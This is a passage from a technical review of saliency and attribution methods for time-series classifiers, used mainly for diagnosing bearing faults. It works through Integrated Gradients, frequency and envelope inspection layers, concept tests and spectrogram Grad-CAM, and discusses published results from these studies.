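$$a = \frac{2}{T}\sum_t x_t\cos\omega t, \qquad b = \frac{2}{T}\sum_t x_t\sin\omega t, \qquad S = a^2 + b^2$$

Using both waves makes the output the same whether the recording starts at a peak, a trough or anywhere between. For this window, *a* is *A* and *b* is zero, so the output is $A^2$. The gradient is

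$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t} = \frac{4}{T}\,(a\cos\omega t + b\sin\omega t) = \frac{4A}{T}\cos\omega t$$

Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline scales the window up from nothing. The gradient grows in proportion, so its average along the path is half its final value. Multiplying by the reading gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_t = \frac{2A^2}{T}\cos^2\omega t$$

The squared cosine averages one half over the window, so the scores add up to exactly $A^2$, the model's output, and the map passes the completeness check. Yet its scores are highest at the wave's peaks and troughs and zero where the wave crosses zero.

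A small change to a peak reading moves the output, while the same change at a crossing has almost no effect, so these scores are defensible. But the ranking depends on when the recording began, which has nothing to do with the machine. If the recorder starts a quarter of a cycle later, the peaks fall where the crossings were, and the bright and dark time steps swap places while the output remains $A^2$. A map that treated all instants alike would be flat, which would not help the engineer either.

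The bright bands on the map appear at twice the vibration's frequency, because peaks and troughs get similar scores. An 80 Hz tone gives 160 bands a second, so an engineer who read the frequency off the map would look for the wrong fault.

A model that ignores frequency can produce the same map. For example, a model that measures only loudness, $S = \frac{2}{T}\sum_t x_t^2$, again outputs $A^2$ for this window, and Integrated Gradients again gives $\frac{2A^2}{T}\cos^2\omega t$ at every step. On a pure tone, then, a maintenance team cannot use the map to determine whether a network has learned a fault frequency or raises an alarm whenever the machine is noisy.

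Real machines produce many tones at once. Add a second one, $B\cos\nu t$, also with a whole number of cycles, which the power-measuring model ignores. The output stays at $A^2$, but the scores become

$$\mathrm{IG}_t = \frac{2A}{T}\cos\omega t\,\big(A\cos\omega t + B\cos\nu t\big)$$

If the ignored tone is five times as strong as the one the model uses, the scores at individual time steps range from about −8 to +12 times their average. The ignored tone's contributions cancel over the window, so the scores still add up correctly, but that tone produces most of the visible pattern.

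Gradient saliency does better here because the second tone doesn't affect the gradient. If the software keeps the sign, the gradient appears as a clean wave at exactly the frequency the model measures, but the usual method takes the absolute value, which doubles the apparent frequency again. This model is far simpler than any trained network, whose gradient would mix many such waves.

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, demonstrated the problem on a small convolutional classifier whose filters they designed by hand so that they knew exactly how it worked. The inputs were cosines of around 1 Hz for one class and 4 Hz for the other. One filter passed frequencies below 2.5 Hz and the other passed those above, and the network averaged the positive part of each filter's response over time. The Integrated Gradients map highlighted time points at regular intervals along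 the wave, and they judged that it didn't make clear how the input led to the output. They chose the example to motivate their own method, which scores frequencies instead of time steps, but the derivation above suggests that the maps for other frequency detectors would be no clearer.

### Accurate networks, uninformative maps

In practice, networks learn their own filters and might learn to use evidence that a time map can show. Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) tested this with ten synthetic experiments in *What about the Latent Space?* They distinguished local patterns, which are short stretches with a distinctive shape, from latent features such as frequency, which describe the whole series and have no position in it.

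Schröder and Zamanian, the two lead authors, describe the data in the appendix to an earlier workshop version. Every series has 300 time steps and is a sum of sine waves, each weaker than the one before. In four experiments, a different wave replaced a stretch of 60 steps in the series of one class, either at the start, near the middle, at the end or at a random position. In the other six, the class depended on the strongest wave's frequency, phase (how far the wave is shifted in time) or amplitude, with one experiment using a single wave and another using ten for each of these features.

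They trained six classifiers. Three were LSTMs: a plain one, one with the input-cell attention that Ismail and colleagues had proposed in 2019, and one with saliency-guided training, a procedure meant to produce cleaner maps. The others were a convolutional network (CNN), the same network with saliency-guided training, and a temporal convolutional network. The accuracies in *What about the Latent Space?* are as follows, where guessing would score about 0.50:

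| Classifier | Local pattern | Frequency | Phase | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| LSTM, saliency-guided | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| LSTM with attention | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| CNN | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| CNN, saliency-guided | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

They explained the classifiers with four methods: Integrated Gradients; DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through the network; LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the window; and Kernel SHAP, a sampling version of SHAP. For the LSTM with attention, they also used the attention weights as a map.

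Schröder and colleagues judged the maps by eye and with numerical scores, and found that the four methods failed systematically when the class depended on a latent feature. Low accuracy can't explain this, since the CNN was 96% accurate on frequency and almost perfect on amplitude. The exceptions are the LSTMs without attention, which were close to guessing on phase, so their maps had little to show.

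The experiments give weaker evidence that maps succeed on local patterns. These patterns should suit a time map, but the plain CNN did worst on them, with only 62% accuracy. A bad map may therefore simply mean that the network had not learned the pattern.

Schröder and colleagues found the LSTM with attention consistently reliable and recommend considering it when other maps are uninformative, although that again means replacing an installed network. They also suggest counterfactual explanations, which show a similar series from the other class for comparison. Their examples make a difference in the height or timing of a peak easy to see. For a small change in bearing fault frequency, an engineer would still have to work out the difference from two dense traces.

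Schröder and colleagues then used data from a real machine to show how serious the problem is. Case Western Reserve University's *Bearing Data Center* offers recordings from a test stand with a two-horsepower electric motor. The experimenters used electric sparks to erode a single pit, between 0.18 and 1 millimetre across, into the inner ring, a ball or the outer ring of a bearing, then ran the motor under loads from zero to three horsepower. Schröder and colleagues trained three classifiers on these data. The LSTM with attention was 98.2% accurate, the saliency-guided CNN 99.3% and the temporal convolutional network 99.9%.

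They chose this dataset because its latent patterns are known. But engineers know these patterns from the physics of the bearing, and a network can score 99% without using that physics. A pitted bearing may be louder than a healthy one or ring differently, and public bearing datasets have other flaws that make high scores easy to get. The uninformative map therefore doesn't show whether the network responds to the fault frequency at all, which is what an engineer most needs to know.

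Schröder and colleagues wrote in their 2023 workshop paper, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series*, that they knew of no method that could highlight latent features in an already trained classifier. Several now exist, including the one by Kechris and colleagues, but older evaluations of time maps should still be read with latent features in mind. On FordA, the engine-noise dataset used in several of the deletion tests described earlier, Rezaei and Liu found a few dominant frequencies in the explanation, while the map over time was complex and hard to read. Some of the poor deletion scores on FordA may come from deleting time steps when the evidence was a frequency.

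### When a window contains both kinds of evidence

Schröder and colleagues advise looking at the maps for a first idea of what the network uses. They say that if a map highlights one segment, the network is probably using a local pattern. This is reasonable, but the network may also be using a frequency.

In *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025) trained a ResNet on synthetic series that contained both a local pattern and a dominant frequency, then explained a prediction with DeepLIFT. The time map highlighted the local pattern and barely showed the frequency. When they explained the same prediction in terms of frequencies, the dominant frequency stood out instead.

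The frequency is faint on the time map because its credit is divided among many time steps. Suppose a local pattern and a tone each contribute half of the output. If the pattern lasts 50 time steps and the tone fills all 1,000, each step of the pattern gets on average 20 times as much credit as each step of the tone. For example, a network might respond both to a bang from a loose bracket and to the hum of a worn bearing. A mechanic would see a clear highlight only on the bang, tighten the bracket and leave the worn bearing in place.

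Choosing a better method would not remove this limit, which comes from the mathematics of signals. The Fourier transform rewrites a series of *N* readings as a list of *N* frequency components. If $N_t$ readings and $N_f$ components are not zero, then

$$N_t\,N_f \ge N$$

A signal can't be both brief in time and narrow in frequency. In a window of 16,000 steps, the number of nonzero time steps multiplied by the number of nonzero frequency components must be at least 16,000. A one-step spike takes up all 16,000 components. A pure tone takes up only two, because the transform lists each tone twice, so it must fill at least 8,000 time steps. An ideal bearing fault of twenty equal clicks, 800 steps apart, takes up 800 components, at multiples of 80 Hz, and 20 × 800 is exactly the minimum. This is why a bearing fault can leave separate marks in time and still need a frequency to identify it.

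Rezaei and colleagues used a version of the inequality that tolerates small non-zero values to check pairs of maps. If the time map and the frequency map are both too concentrated to describe one signal, they must show different features, and the engineer should see both. A pair that passes may still show different features, because the check misses many cases. With series containing both features, it flagged 76% of the ResNet's DeepLIFT maps for one class and none for the other.

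### Faults that do happen at a moment

Many industrial faults occur at a definite time, and for these a time map shows something an engineer would want to know. The table compares them with faults that have no definite time.

| Fault | What the recording contains | What a faithful time map can offer |
|---|---|---|
| A valve sticks | the flow stops following the valve's command | the moment at which they part |
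| A seal bursts | a sudden step down in pressure | the step |
| A sensor cable works loose | isolated spikes | the spikes |
| An outer ring cracks | evenly spaced impacts | marks whose spacing the engineer must measure |
| A rotor is unbalanced | stronger vibration at the shaft's rate | bands across the whole window |
| A heat exchanger slowly fouls | a drift over weeks | very little, if a window covers a few hours |

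For a valve, a seal or a cable, the highlighted moment is useful even without an explanation of the mechanism, because the engineer can look up what the operators and controllers did just before it and what the other sensors recorded at that moment. A map that marks only the edge of a pressure step would work as well for this as one that also marks the low pressure that follows.

Some evidence supports using maps this way. *Driving cell response through deep learning*, a study of simulated cell cultures, first tested CAM on artificial series in which only one region contained the signal. It reports average maps with high values in that region and low or negligible values elsewhere. The test was easy, since every classifier recognised the entire dataset. Averaging over a class also hides failures on individual windows.

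Harder tests show that maps can miss a local fault that isn't conspicuous. *ShapeX* (2025) compares explanation methods on synthetic series in which a short motif determines the class. Two earlier methods built for time series, TimeX and TimeX++, did much worse when the motif was no taller than the surrounding wave. They seem to mark outliers whether or not those outliers decide the class. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline may well share this tendency, because it multiplies the average gradient by the size of the reading. A map could then highlight a harmless spike instead of the small dip that indicates the fault.

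Slow changes in the background can also hide a local fault. Rezaei and Liu built series that wandered over a wide range, with a small rise or fall that determined the class, much as a slight pressure loss might occur while an engine warms up. Occlusion failed completely to find this change when they replaced readings directly, but located it clearly when they expressed the same network's input as changes from one time step to the next. Taking differences also magnifies rapid sensor noise relative to slow changes, so this approach should work better for smooth signals, such as temperatures, than for rough ones.

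## Can the explanation be given in the quantities engineers use?

To give zero a meaning, Rezaei and Liu converted each window before explaining it and had the network reverse the conversion. This approach works with any conversion that software can reverse exactly, including the Fourier transform, so an explanation method can score the frequencies in a recording even when the network accepts only the raw waveform.

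### A spectrum in front of a trained network

Let *f* be the trained network, *x* a window and *T* the conversion, so that $z = T(x)$ is the window's spectrum. Now define a second model:

$$g(z) = f\big(T^{-1}(z)\big)$$

The model $g = f \circ T^{-1}$ takes a spectrum, turns it back into a waveform and passes the waveform to the original network *f*. Because $T^{-1}$ exactly undoes *T*, the transform from waveform to spectrum, $g(T(x))$ equals $f(x)$ for every window *x*. The new model therefore makes the same predictions as *f* without retraining, but its inputs are frequency components, so its explanation map has a score for each frequency.

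In the Fourier case, the inverse transform rebuilds each reading by adding up waves:

$$x_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{k} r_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{N} + \varphi_k\right)$$

Here $r_k$ is the strength of wave *k* and $\varphi_k$ is its phase, which sets where its peaks fall. The sum has fixed weights, so software can attach it to the network as one more layer. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, explained networks this way with layer-wise relevance propagation. That method passes the output back one layer at a time and divides it among each layer's inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If reading *n* has the score $R_n$, then wave *k* gets

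$$R_k = \frac{r_k}{\sqrt N}\sum_n \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{N} + \varphi_k\right)\frac{R_n}{x_n}$$

The fraction $R_n/x_n$ is the credit per unit of reading $n$. The sum measures how closely this credit rises and falls with wave *k*, and the factor in front scales the result by the wave's strength. The frequency scores add up to the same total as the time scores. The formula also converts Integrated Gradients scores if the baseline is all zeros, because scaling a waveform from zero scales its spectrum by the same factor.

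The frequency map fixes the problem with the pure tone in the previous section, where the model measured a tone of amplitude *A* but an ignored tone of amplitude *B* dominated the time map. It gives the first tone exactly $A^2$ and the second zero. For the model that measures only loudness, it would give $A^2$ to the first tone and $B^2$ to the second. The frequency map can therefore distinguish a network that has learned one frequency from one that reacts to any noise, provided that the window contains more than one tone.

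Vielhaben and colleagues show the same improvement on a network trained to tell a speaker's sex from raw recordings of spoken digits. For one recording, the time map was spread fairly evenly over the loud part, while the frequency map concentrated on a fundamental between 180 and 200 Hz, typical of female voices, and on its multiples.

### Envelope analysis

For a bearing, the ordinary spectrum is often the wrong choice. The ringing after each impact is at several thousand hertz, and the impact rate appears only as the spacing between peaks around that frequency. Suppose a 3,000 Hz vibration swells and fades 80 times a second:

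$$x(t) = \big(1 + \tfrac12\cos(2\pi\cdot 80\,t)\big)\cos(2\pi\cdot 3000\,t)$$

The signal's spectrum has peaks at 2,920, 3,000 and 3,080 Hz but no peak at 80 Hz. In a real recording, noise often hides the two smaller peaks.

Engineers solve this with envelope analysis, which extracts the outline of the vibration and discards the fast oscillation inside it:

1. Compute the Hilbert transform $H(x)$, a copy of the signal in which every frequency component lags by a quarter of a cycle.
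2. Combine the two into the envelope, $e = \sqrt{x^2 + H(x)^2}$.
3. Take the Fourier transform of the envelope.

The result is the envelope spectrum. In the example, the envelope is the expression in the large brackets, and its spectrum has a peak at exactly 80 Hz, the outer-ring fault frequency of the bearing used earlier. Some engineers also divide the frequencies by the shaft's rotation rate, as *An interpretable deep learning method for bearing fault diagnosis* (2023) describes. At 1,500 revolutions per minute the shaft turns 25 times a second, so the fault appears at 3.2 times the rotation rate. At 900 revolutions per minute the impacts slow to 48 a second, but the ratio is still 3.2.

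Decker and colleagues worked out how to put this analysis in front of a trained network. The envelope alone is not enough to rebuild the waveform, so they also store the phase, $\theta = \arg(x + iH(x))$, which records where the fast oscillation is in its cycle at each moment. Multiplying the envelope by the cosine of the phase restores the signal exactly. If $z$ is the envelope spectrum and $F^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, the model to explain is

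$$g(z;\theta) = f\big(F^{-1}(z)\cdot\cos\theta\big)$$

The explanation method may vary $z$ but must keep the phase $\theta$ as recorded. Computing the waveform from $z$ is then again a weighted sum, which adds one layer to the network. Any method that works on the original network also works on the extended one.

### What the fixed phase hides

The phase contains the pitch of the ringing, because it advances faster for a 3,400 Hz vibration than for a 2,900 Hz one. If a network recognises damaged bearings by the pitch at which they ring, an envelope map can't show that. The map still won't be blank, because Integrated Gradients must distribute the whole output and so attributes it to whichever envelope frequencies are present.

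This can make a network look much better than it is. In the example above, suppose the network measures only the power at 3,080 Hz. With the phase fixed at that of a 3,000 Hz vibration, the signal can have power at 3,080 Hz only if the envelope varies at 80 Hz. The envelope map therefore attributes the network's output entirely to 80 Hz, the fault frequency, and an engineer would conclude that the network diagnoses bearings as an expert does. But a steady whine at 3,080 Hz with no impacts would set off the same alarm. At 900 revolutions per minute, the outer peaks would move to 2,952 and 3,048 Hz, and the network would miss the fault.

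Methods that remove components one at a time have a different problem. Removing the constant part of the envelope in the example leaves $\frac12\cos(2\pi\cdot 80\,t)$, which is negative half the time. An envelope cannot be negative, and the waveform built from this cosine swells 160 times a second instead of 80. The network then responds to a signal whose envelope spectrum differs from the intended one.

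*CS-SHAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores the ringing frequency and the impact rate together. The method splits the recording into short overlapping pieces, computes the power at each frequency in each piece, and then takes a second Fourier transform of how that power varies over time. This gives a map with the ringing frequency on one axis and the impact rate on the other. The paper computes the scores with SHAP, but gradient methods could use the same conversion.

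They compared the maps on outer-ring faults from the Case Western Reserve test stand, with a network that classified every test recording correctly. The faulty recording contained ringing at about 2.9 kHz and 3.4 kHz that grew and faded at the fault frequency of 108 Hz. An envelope map highlighted 108 Hz but could not show which ringing mattered, while the two-axis map attributed more of the prediction to the 3.4 kHz ringing. An ordinary frequency map failed on an inner-ring fault by giving both positive and negative scores to the region near 3.3 kHz, where inner-ring and ball faults both ring.

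They also simulated recordings with known combinations of ringing frequency and impact rate for each class. The two-axis map matched these combinations and showed that the network classified recordings as healthy mainly because the fault components were missing. They judged the maps by eye, so the experiments support the choice of axes better than they support any particular score. This conversion also keeps the phase of each short piece fixed.

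### Does agreement with engineers predict performance?

Decker and colleagues used their envelope maps to test whether a network that relies on the fault frequency is also more dependable. Paderborn University had published recordings of six undamaged bearings, six with artificially damaged outer rings and five whose outer rings had failed in accelerated wear tests. Real damage is usually less regular than a cut made with a tool, so a network trained only on artificial faults may not recognise it.

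They trained a CNN, an LSTM and a fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every time step. The training set had 10,950 quarter-second windows, about 52% of them with artificial faults, all recorded at 1,500 revolutions per minute. In one test, the networks had to distinguish 4,059 windows with real faults from healthy vibrations. Another test used 3,070 windows recorded at 900 revolutions per minute, 45% of them with real faults.

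For comparison, they built a simple rule from envelope analysis. It raises an alarm if the fault frequency and its multiples contain more than a certain share of the energy in the envelope spectrum. They picked the best threshold separately for each dataset, including the test data, which gave the rule an advantage over the networks.

Each cell gives precision, the share of alarms that were correct, followed by recall, the share of faults found:

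| Detector | Artificial faults, 1,500 rpm (training data) | Real faults | Real faults, 900 rpm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.992 / 0.999 | 0.988 / 0.956 | 0.994 / 0.581 |
| LSTM | 0.995 / 0.993 | 0.991 / 0.814 | 0.996 / 0.524 |
| Fully connected | 0.980 / 0.996 | 0.958 / 0.639 | 0.487 / 0.462 |
| Envelope rule | 0.949 / 0.815 | 0.701 / 0.751 | 0.657 / 0.844 |

The three networks have almost the same training results, so nobody could have used those results to predict which one would work well on real faults.

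To see whether the maps could, Decker and colleagues measured how much of each map fell on the frequencies an engineer would check. They counted everything within 2% of the fault frequency and its ten harmonics. Let $I$ be this set of frequencies and $\phi_i$ the score of frequency *i*. The first measure is the share of the total score that falls in the set:

$$\mathrm{IAS} = \frac{\sum_{i\in I}|\phi_i|}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

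The second is a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

$$\mathrm{ISNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_{i\in I}\phi_i^2}{\sum_{i\notin I}\phi_i^2}$$

Zero decibels means the two groups of frequencies have equal energy in the map. For each network, they averaged both measures over 200 windows from the training set and 200 from the 900 rpm set, all classified as faulty. They repeated this with Integrated Gradients, GradSHAP, Shapley values and LIME.

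On faults that the envelope rule could also detect, agreement with engineers was highest for the CNN, followed by the LSTM and then the fully connected network. Recall on real faults followed the same order, at 0.956, 0.814 and 0.639. For example, the CNN identified one real fault, and its envelope map peaked at the fault frequency. The fully connected network missed the same fault, and its map highlighted several unrelated peaks. Someone comparing the three networks' maps before seeing any real fault would have picked the one with the highest recall.

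This is weak evidence that the method works in general. Three networks can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings would agree one time in six. The ranking is also a poor guide to how well a network will perform. At 900 revolutions per minute, the CNN still had the highest recall of the three, but it missed 42% of the faults. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.73, compared with 0.74 for the simple envelope rule.

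The drop at the new speed is expected from the example of the 3,080 Hz detector. The networks receive the vibration but not the shaft speed, and all the training windows were recorded at the same speed. A network could learn the impact rate at 1,500 revolutions per minute as a fixed number, get a perfect alignment score and still fail when the shaft slows down. Agreement with the engineer's frequency at one speed does not show that the network has learned how that frequency changes with speed.

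The alignment scores also need a baseline, which is hard to guess because the spectrum is so large. For the bearing with 80 impacts a second, a quarter-second window at 64,000 samples a second has about 8,000 envelope frequencies, spaced 4 Hz apart. The fault frequency and its ten harmonics, with the 2% tolerance, cover 55 of them, so a map spread evenly over the whole spectrum would get a share of 0.7%. But an envelope varies slowly, so its energy tends to lie at low frequencies, and a map spread evenly below 900 Hz would get about 25% without favouring the fault frequency. Computing the same share for an impact rate that no fault in the bearing produces would show how much of the score is specific to the fault.

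On faults that the envelope rule could not detect, all three networks had much lower alignment, and the signal-to-noise ratio was negative. Decker and colleagues conclude that the networks use other characteristics for these faults. The networks found faults that the standard analysis misses, which is one reason to use them. Engineers most need an explanation for these faults, but the envelope map can show only that the evidence lies elsewhere. That evidence might be a symptom of damage or a peculiarity of the test stand.

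### Choosing what to explain in

Engineers diagnosing bearings already know they want an envelope spectrum. For other machines, someone has to choose how to convert the signal, and that choice affects the explanation as much as the explanation method does.

Rezaei and Liu assume that a sparser map, with its score concentrated on fewer inputs, is easier to understand. On that assumption, software can explain a prediction in several spaces and pick the one with the sparsest map. But the choice may depend on how sparsity is measured. For one window of household power data, the frequency map was slightly sparser by Shannon entropy, the usual measure, at 3.35 against 3.50 for the time map (lower is sparser). By Rezaei and Liu's own measure, which accounts for the different lengths of the two maps, the time map was sparser, at 0.80 against 0.40 (higher is sparser). Sparsity also does not measure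 faithfulness. The envelope map of the 3,080 Hz detector is misleading even though it has a single peak and is therefore as sparse as possible.

Kechris and colleagues extended Integrated Gradients to any differentiable, invertible transform, including complex-valued ones such as the Fourier transform. In their hand-designed two-filter classifier, the new map assigns all the attribution to the one frequency in the input. That attribution equals the tone's amplitude multiplied by the filter's gain at that frequency, divided by π. The new map therefore shows the filter's effect, which the time map did not.

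The test on a real network used a model that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist, where arm movements add other frequencies to the signal. In a window with an error of 0.9 beats per minute, the map highlighted the heart rate and twice that rate. In a window with an error of 27 beats per minute, it highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart. Such a map could similarly help a maintenance team by showing that an alarm came from a neighbouring machine's frequency.

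They also ran deletion tests, in which removing the top 3% of frequency components changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average and removing the top 3% of time steps changed it by 10. Some of this gap would appear even if both maps were equally good. A pulse wave has nearly all its energy in a few frequencies, so removing 3% of the components can remove most of the signal, while removing 3% of the time steps leaves most of it in place. Removing equal amounts of energy would be a fairer comparison.

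No conversion was best on every dataset. Kechris and colleagues compared theirs with the 2025 time-based method of Jang and colleagues, using the latter's cumulative deletion score. On Wafer, a chip-making dataset, the Fourier version did best, with 0.77 against 0.67. On boiler sensor readings, Fourier scored 1.23 and the time-based method 1.26 when average values replaced the deleted ones. For slow process data, a split into trend and repeating cycle may be more useful than frequencies. Kechris and colleagues tried this split on a forecasting network and traced most of its long-range error to an underestimated trend. Fouling in a heat exchanger also shows up as a trend, but they did not test that case.

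Kechris and colleagues warn that a badly chosen conversion still produces clean-looking maps, which may mislead. The experts who choose the conversion usually also judge whether the map makes sense. If they explain every bearing network in envelope frequencies, they will get an answer in those terms whether or not the network relies on them.

### Asking about a concept directly

Another approach is to give the network examples of a pattern and measure whether it responds to that pattern. Image researchers do this with concepts such as stripes. For vibration data, Decker and colleagues used ringing that repeats at the fault frequency.

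They simulated the examples. In each one, evenly spaced impacts set off decaying vibrations, and random noise is added. In the positive examples the impacts come at the fault frequency, while everything else varies, including the pitch and size of the ringing and the noise. In the negative examples the impact rate varies too, so the two groups differ only in whether the impacts come at the fault frequency.

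The test, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), has three steps:

1. Feed both groups through the trained network, record the activations in the layer just before the output, and fit a linear classifier that separates the groups. The direction from negative to positive examples represents the concept.
2. For each real recording of the fault, compute the derivative of the fault score along that direction.
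3. Report the share of recordings for which the derivative is positive.

A score of 100% means that more of the concept would raise the fault score in every recording. The method avoids the fixed-phase problem because the examples vary the ringing frequency freely. But step 1 works only if a straight boundary can separate the two groups in the network's activations.

Decker and colleagues tested five architectures from image work, adapted to vibration signals, on the Case Western and Paderborn recordings. The fault-frequency concept was clearly separable in only two, ResNet and DenseNet, which both have connections that skip layers. The other three still reached high accuracy on the Case Western data. This suggests that a network can do well on those data without a simple internal representation of the fault frequency, though it may have a more complicated one that the test would miss.

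The test applied to two networks, and its results depended on the data. On the Case Western recordings, DenseNet had higher concept scores than ResNet at every speed and for both fault types, although the two were almost equally accurate. On Paderborn's artificial faults, the scores were mostly around 50% or well below it, so for most recordings more of the concept would not have raised the fault score. This fits poorly with the envelope study, where the CNN trained on artificial Paderborn faults relied most on the fault frequency. The networks and tasks were different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but neither shows that networks trained on these faults generally learn the physics.

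On Paderborn's real faults, DenseNet scored about 80% for outer-ring damage and much lower for inner-ring damage. It also classified inner-ring damage less accurately, recognising 772 of 1,289 windows (60%) compared with 1,013 of 1,136 (89%) for outer-ring damage. Decker and colleagues link the low score to the poor accuracy, a useful lead for improving the network. But with one network and two fault types, there was an even chance that the lower score would coincide with the lower accuracy by accident.

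### Letting the network supply the concepts

TCAV can test only the concepts that someone thought to simulate. Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026), in *CENDRe*, instead look for the patterns that a convolutional network already distinguishes. They combine each time step's activations from several layers into one list of numbers, group similar lists into 50 small clusters, and merge those into a few concepts. The method chooses the number of concepts automatically. A presence score measures how much a time step resembles its own concept and differs from the other concepts. The gradient of that score, passed back through an inverse Fourier layer, shows which frequencies make up the concept. This step again keeps each wave's phase fixed and varies only its power.

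The test used synthetic series in which narrow frequency bands, 5 Hz wide, determined the class. The concepts' time maps had no interpretable pattern, while their frequency maps concentrated on particular bands. On average, the concepts scored 0.51 out of 1 for how well they matched the planted bands, and 0.79 for whether the important concepts were the relevant ones. The 0.51 is hard to interpret because the measure also treats the absence of a band as something to find. The region without the band can be nearly the whole spectrum, so an unfocused map would probably get considerable credit too.

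On the Case Western bearings, one concept had a sharp peak near 2,000 Hz, and two others were concentrated more weakly around 800 to 1,000 Hz. On the Paderborn bearings, two different architectures relied on the same four bands, at roughly 0.6 to 1.3, 2, 3.4 and 10 kHz. This agreement suggests that the bands come from the data rather than from chance in one training run.

Holzapfel and colleagues describe the Case Western bands as characteristic fault frequencies, but the impact rates in those recordings are far lower, near 108 Hz for the outer ring and 162 Hz for the inner ring. The bands are more likely to be ringing frequencies, and Holzapfel and colleagues themselves place the Paderborn bands in the region where the structure resonates. The ringing frequency depends on the housing and mounting as well as the damage, so a network that relies on it may fail on another machine. The extracted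 bands can't show whether the networks also use the impact rate, because an ordinary spectrum shows that rate only as the spacing between peaks. Passing the same concepts back through an envelope layer could test this.

### A frequency the engineer can check

With all of these maps, the engineer still has to compare a highlighted frequency with the calculated fault frequency. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, make the network output a frequency alongside its diagnosis, and software compares it with the calculated one. The typical error was about 6 Hz on segments of 1,024 samples, and the extra output did not measurably reduce diagnostic accuracy.

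A large difference between the two frequencies can be a sign that the diagnosis is wrong. In randomly chosen pairs of one wrong and one correct diagnosis, the wrong one had the larger difference 97% of the time on one dataset and 87% on another. The network's ordinary confidence did better on the same measure, at 98% and 97%. The frequency difference still helped to separate correct from wrong diagnoses among those the network was most confident about, where an additional check is most useful.

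However, the network may not be measuring the frequency it outputs. At a single shaft speed, each fault has one fault frequency, so the network could learn to output the frequency that matches its diagnosis without detecting any rhythm in the vibration. When the diagnosis is uncertain, it might output a value between two fault frequencies, and the gap between that value and the diagnosed fault's frequency would be another measure of its confidence. One of the datasets mixes shaft speeds, which makes this shortcut harder, but a network could still memorise the frequencies for a handful of speeds. Testing it at a speed missing from the training data would show whether the predicted frequency changes with shaft speed.

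## Does turning the signal into a picture solve the problem?

Transform layers convert only the explanation, and the network still takes the raw waveform as input. A more common shortcut is to convert the input. The engineer turns each recording into a picture, usually a spectrogram, trains an image network on the pictures, and runs Grad-CAM exactly as on photographs. A spectrogram shows time along one axis, frequency along the other, and the strength of each frequency at each moment as brightness.

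Turning the signal into a picture is popular because it works well for prediction. *Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Bearing Fault Diagnosis Using STFT Spectrograms*, a thesis, tested XceptionNet-71, a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs, on spectrograms from ten classes of bearing condition. The network's average F1 score was 0.998, and it separated the classes better than models that received the spectrogram flattened into a single row.

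Converting the signal to a spectrogram also solves part of the explanation problem. An attribution map over time spreads the importance of a steady tone across the whole window. In a spectrogram, the tone appears as a bright horizontal line, and Grad-CAM can highlight that line at its frequency.

### What the picture leaves out

To make a spectrogram, software cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and takes the Fourier transform of each. With a sampling rate of $f$ and frames of $M$ samples, each frame lasts $M/f$ seconds and the rows of the picture are $f/M$ hertz apart. Longer frames therefore give finer frequency resolution but coarser time resolution.

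The outer-ring fault on the Case Western test stand produces 108 impacts a second, recorded at 12,000 samples a second. Frames of 64 samples last about 5 milliseconds, so closely spaced frames show each impact as a separate vertical stripe. Frames of 1,200 samples last a tenth of a second and merge the impacts, so the same fault appears as horizontal lines 108 Hz apart.

A common spectrogram setting shows neither the separate impacts nor the separate spectral lines clearly. In *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, Liefstingh, Taal and colleagues (2021), engineers at the bearing maker SKF, used frames of 256 samples with 50% overlap, a typical choice in the literature. This gives 94 frames a second, too few to follow 108 impacts a second. The rows are 47 Hz apart and each line blurs over about two of them, so lines 108 Hz apart barely separate. *Harnessing Vision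 Models for Time Series Analysis* (2025), a survey of such encodings, lists the need to choose a suitable window among the spectrogram's limitations.

Grad-CAM adds further blur. In the simpler of the two networks that Liefstingh and colleagues trained, the map covers half a second and 6,000 Hz with 37 × 37 positions. Each position spans 162 Hz, which is more than the distance between two of the lines that identify the crack.

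Scaling the brightness can also hide a change in vibration strength. Liefstingh and colleagues took the logarithm of the power and stretched each picture to use the full range of brightness. If the vibration doubles in strength at every frequency, the logarithm adds the same constant to every pixel and the stretching removes it. The picture doesn't change, so neither the network nor its map can show the increase.

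Engineers with several sensors often put each signal in a different colour channel of one picture. *Spectrogram-Based CNN Autoencoder for One-Class Anomaly Detection in Machining Vibration Signals* (2026) describes a system for broaching, a cutting process, that puts the vibration in three directions into the red, green and blue channels. An ordinary first layer adds the channels together, so a Grad-CAM map of such a picture couldn't show which direction mattered.

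### A shift along frequency

An image network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears, which suits both axes of a photograph but only the time axis of a spectrogram. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026) explains that moving a pattern far along the frequency axis can turn it into a different sound, while moving it along the time axis does not.

For the example bearing, which has 8 balls and turns 25 times a second, a line at 80 Hz in the envelope's spectrogram indicates a cracked outer ring and a line at 120 Hz a cracked inner ring. The two pictures differ only in the line's vertical position. A network that averages its feature maps over the whole picture, as CAM requires, has little information for telling them apart, whereas one that ends in dense layers can do so because it has a separate weight for each position.

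Even then, Grad-CAM gives each filter one weight for all frequencies, just as it gave XCM's filters one weight for all sensors. Grad-CAM can therefore highlight a tone that had no effect on the diagnosis as strongly as the tone that determined it.

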